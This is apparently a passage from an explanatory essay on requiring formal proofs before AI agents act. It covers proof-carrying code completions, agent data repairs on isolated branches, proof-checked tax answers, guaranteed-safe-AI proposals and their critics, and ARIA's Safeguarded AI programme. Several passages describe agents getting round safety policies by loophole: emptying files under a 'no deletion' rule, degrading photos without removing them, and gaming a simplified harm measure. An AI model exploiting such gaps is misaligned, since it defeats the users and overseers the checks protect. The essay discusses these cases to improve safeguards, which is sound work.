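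Candidates 1, 2 and 3 each conflicted with the user's answers at least twice, so only candidate 4 remained. The user did not have to read any of the patterns.

In controlled studies, PICK significantly improved people's accuracy with text patterns and access rules. With temporal logic, it let novices do as well as people trained in the notation. If the user's answers rule out every candidate, PICK reports that none fits, which is safer than accepting the AI's first attempt.

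People make mistakes with examples too. In early trials, PICK dropped a candidate after one disagreement, and many participants ended up with no candidates at all. This happened noticeably less often after Prasad and colleagues raised the limit to two disagreements. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system that can search millions of formulas in a similar way, but each answer eliminates every formula that disagrees with it, so a single wrong answer could eliminate the right one.

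Like voting between specifications, PICK can miss a mistake that all the candidates share. Users can add their own examples, but they would have to think of one that exposes the mistake. The method also needs a language in which software can compute exactly where two candidates differ, which is impossible for programs in general.

### Who took part, and the word "verified"

Few of these participants resembled a principal with no technical background. Kaufman and Murali tested programmers, Ma and colleagues tested graduate students trained in the notation, and most of Hoxha and colleagues' students were studying engineering or computer science. Siu and colleagues came closest, recruiting many participants from a pool of general-public volunteers. Even these volunteers had instructions, practice questions and a financial incentive to concentrate, which someone glancing at an agent's specification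 would not have.

Most principals will never see the specification. An agent or a company will tell them that a program is "formally verified", and they may think this covers parts of the program that have no proof. These experiments tested how well people judge specifications, assertions and examples, but did not measure what lay people infer from the word "verified".

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much the term "formally verified" misleads people and how much a better description helps. They could tell one group that a compression program is "formally verified" and give another group a short statement of what the proof covers. Both groups would then say which failures the proof rules out, such as losing data, crashing on a malicious file or producing a compressed file larger than the original, and the researchers would compare their answers.

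## Requiring a proof before an AI agent acts

People in these experiments often judged specifications poorly. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because an expert writes one safety policy for a host, and the host's users never have to read the policy. Several researchers now propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, with the agent in place of the unknown programmer. The software that carries out the agent's actions does so only after the agent supplies a proof that they obey a policy.

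In *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act*, the computer scientist Erik Meijer (2026) proposes that an AI agent submit its whole plan as a program, with a proof that the plan is safe. A separate component checks the proof and carries out the plan only if the proof is valid. Checking the agent's final answer can't prevent accidents, because the agent may destroy a file and then return a harmless sentence. For example, while Meijer was preparing a talk on this subject, Claude Code ran a command that blanked one of his source files.

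In a small example, a plan can read a file, remove a file or finish with an answer. The policy, "no deletion", has two rules:

- A plan that only finishes is safe.
- A plan that reads a file and then continues is safe if the rest of it is safe whatever the file contains.

No rule covers removing a file, so a plan that removes one has no proof. The words "whatever the file contains" rule out a plan that deletes something only when it reads a particular sentence.

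The policy does not limit which files the agent may read. It might not have saved Meijer's file either, since the command emptied the file without deleting it. The example has no operation for writing to a file, but a coding agent needs one. If someone added that operation and always allowed it, a plan could empty every file and still satisfy "no deletion".

Three research projects have built working prototypes of related ideas:

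| | Code completions (2024) | Data repairs (2025) | Tax and other answers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the policy | The tool's developers; the user picks from a list | The data's owner | A named authority |
| What the checker examines | Each file operation in the code | The tables the agent produced | Whether the answer follows from the inputs under the published rules |
| Proof or test | Proof | Test | Proof |
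| What the user sees | Safety properties in plain language, then the code | Repaired tables, or no change | An answer that a separate program has accepted |

### Code completions with a safety proof

*Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) describes a system for programmers who ask a language model to write code. The programmer picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path contains the pattern `..`". Those two dots mean "go up one folder", and attackers use them to reach files outside the folder a program should stay in.

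The system works as follows:

1. The developers list every operation that could do harm, such as opening or writing a file. The model's code can reach files only through these operations.
2. The chosen property becomes a precondition on each operation.
3. The model writes the code in Dafny and has to show its built-in verifier that every call meets the precondition.
4. The verifier runs on the user's own computer. If it rejects the code, the model sees the errors and tries again, up to a limit of five attempts.

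The user never writes any logic and can reuse the same property for every request. The company that runs the model can't secretly make the code violate the property, because the verifier would reject that code.

Kamran and colleagues tried this on one task, a function that adds a file name to the path of a documents folder. Without the system, GPT-4 wrote Python code that would accept the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder. With the system, it wrote Dafny code that passed on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents.

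The proof covers less than a user might expect. GPT-4's function has a precondition that the file name contains no dangerous pattern, which leaves testing the name to whatever program calls the function. If that program is also written in Dafny, the verifier will check the call. If it is ordinary unverified code that passes on a name typed by a stranger, the function offers no protection.

Kamran and colleagues also translated the properties into preconditions by hand and read the code themselves to confirm that it performed the requested task. The proof didn't cover either step.

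### Data repairs on an isolated branch

Companies run pipelines, series of programs that turn raw data into tables other people use. When a pipeline breaks, an engineer has to repair it without damaging the tables already in use. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) had AI agents attempt such repairs on Bauplan, their company's data platform.

The agent works on a branch, a version of the data that it can change without affecting anyone else. The data's owner writes a function that examines the branch and returns true or false. The platform merges the branch into the live data only if the function returns true.

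To test the system, Tagliabue and Greco broke a pipeline by giving it incompatible versions of two software packages. Some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed to repair it, but even then the platform showed no disruption or unsafe behavior. This was a demonstration, and Tagliabue and Greco report no success rates.

The title rightly puts "proof-carrying" in quotation marks, because the owner's function is a test, not a proof. If the function required only that a table of taxi trips contain at least one trip and no negative fares, an agent that accidentally dropped half the trips would still pass. The function examines only the tables the agent has just produced, whereas a proof about the pipeline's code could cover all future data.

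Isolation protects the owner even when the test is weak. The agent's code has no internet access, the owner can insist on a human review before any merge, and anyone with the right permissions can restore an earlier version. Being able to undo an action may help a non-expert more than a proof of a property they don't understand. But an agent can't undo sending an email or making a payment.

### Tax answers with a proof of compliance

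Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, apply the idea to answers instead of programs. An authority, such as a tax office, publishes its rules as a formal condition on inputs and outputs. The AI returns an answer with a proof that the condition is met, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer. They built versions for tax calculations, self-driving cars and explanations of online recommendations.

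Suppose the published rule is that people pay 20% of any income above £10,000, and a person's signed documents show an income of £35,000. The AI answers that the tax is £5,000. The proof shows that £35,000 is £25,000 above the threshold, and that 20% of £25,000 is £5,000. If the AI had answered £4,500, it could not have proved that answer.

For a rule this simple, the checking program could calculate the tax itself. A proof would help more with a claim such as "no permitted combination of deductions gives a lower bill", which might take very many calculations to confirm.

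Before acting, the user also records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment fixes the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time, but keeps them private until an audit. If the tax office later disputes the return, the user can show which rules they followed. A related proposal, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026), would let a verifier check an agent's action without seeing all the private data behind it.

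Avni and colleagues state that their system doesn't establish whether the inputs are genuine or the formal rules are correct. If a taxpayer forgot to declare a second job, the calculated tax would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

A taxpayer who relied on formal tax rules that contained a mistake would have a good defense if the tax office had written them, but probably a much weaker one if the taxpayer's own AI had translated them from the law. AI translation of tax law into formal rules is already a research topic, as in *Law And Order* (2026).

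### Guaranteed safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes requiring proofs from all powerful AI. A DNA synthesizer, a military drone or an AI chip would contain secure hardware that allowed an action only with a proof that the action met a formal specification. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would need an AI to design it, chips to run the AI, a machine to make the DNA and drones to spread the virus, and each of these would require a proof of safety. AI could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and humans would remain in charge of the specifications.

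Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than a proof can guarantee control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find a way to do so. This argument is reasonable for a computer that the axioms describe completely. But no set of axioms describes everything in a real laboratory, so a proof of safety could be valid even if the laboratory were unsafe.

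They also expect that deployed AI systems will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Instead, AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program. The leading AI models of 2026 are still neural networks.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three parts:

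- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The verifier may supply a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. As with other proof checkers, people don't have to understand the AI or the proof, but they must trust the world model. In the packet-filter experiment, the world model was a description of a processor, but for an AI that designs DNA, it would have to describe how molecules cause disease.

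Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose an AI has a proof that it will stay safe for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The AI will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They suggest that an AI could run for a limited period and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again.

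### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, software would lack accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one biological proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

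Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every harmful effect the AI might have.

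Human behavior is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the AI to be safe across a wide range of possible behavior. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, asked how this could work for an AI able to exploit human psychology. If the range is too narrow, the proof won't cover some reactions, but if it includes everything a person could physically do, hardly any advice will be provably harmless, because somebody could always misuse it.

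Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure can replace it, but a capable AI may find ways to satisfy the measure while still doing harm. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal definition of good behavior, and that AI can help by finding cases where two proposed specifications differ. They recommend starting with easier goals, such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials.

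The easier goals are convincing, but they don't show that the general problem can be solved. Meijer points out that a proof system can't determine what a policy means if nobody has defined it.

A valid proof can also fail to protect a system against physical effects that the proof's model of the system leaves out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover the hardware too, with sensors that detect tampering and erase secret keys. They admit that an attacker might set off these defenses to disable a device.

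Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also worried that a proof based on current physics might stop being relevant when physical theories change. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely reliable in many conditions, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. This seems right, and ordinary gaps in the model are a much bigger problem than new physics.

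Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the AI while it ran and switch to a backup system if the world model seemed wrong. This makes sense because the guarantee depends on the world model. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee, but that criticism applies better to the name "guaranteed safe", which a non-expert could easily take as a promise about the real world.

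### The UK programme in 2026

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to test these ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA hoped for safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

The programme has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper and moved the money to tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

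Nora Ammann, the new director, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

By early December, ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to its web page. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks their software.

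ARIA attributes these changes to fast AI progress and slow diplomacy, not to the critics. But the critics' objections are weakest for software, because engineers can describe a program much more completely than a cell or a society. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems.

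Ammann also writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is funding research on how to help them do so.

### Expert policies and translated policies

An expert can write one policy for many users, as with a list of file-safety properties or a tax office's rules. A company can do the same for its own agents. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) proposes automatically checking agents' plans against formal versions of business rules.

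But people also give agents personal instructions, such as "don't delete any of my photos", for which no expert has written a policy. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a person writing the formal specification and leaving the code and proof to AI. Someone who can't write a specification would need an AI to translate their words into one, and might not notice if the translation changed their meaning.

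Suppose the agent translates the instruction about photos as "never remove a file from the photo folder". To save space, it then replaces every photo with a tiny, blurred copy. It has removed no files, so its proof is valid.

A translated policy protects a non-expert less well than a policy written by an expert. An expert who wrote a photo policy for a million people would probably think of overwriting. If the expert missed it, one of those people would probably find the mistake, and correcting it once would protect everyone. A translated policy may have only one user, who can't read it, and the agent that wrote it may also be the agent it restricts.

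An expert's policy can expose every user to the same mistake, as Special J's false rule did. It may also serve its author's interests more than the user's. For example, a shop's rules for its sales agent might prevent unauthorized discounts but still let the agent sell people things they don't need.

As a compromise, experts could write and test policies with blanks for users to fill in. For example, a policy could limit an agent's total spending, including fees and recurring charges, to an amount the user chooses. The user would then have to judge only that number. This wouldn't help with a vague request like "book me somewhere nice", but it would limit how much the agent could spend if it misunderstood.
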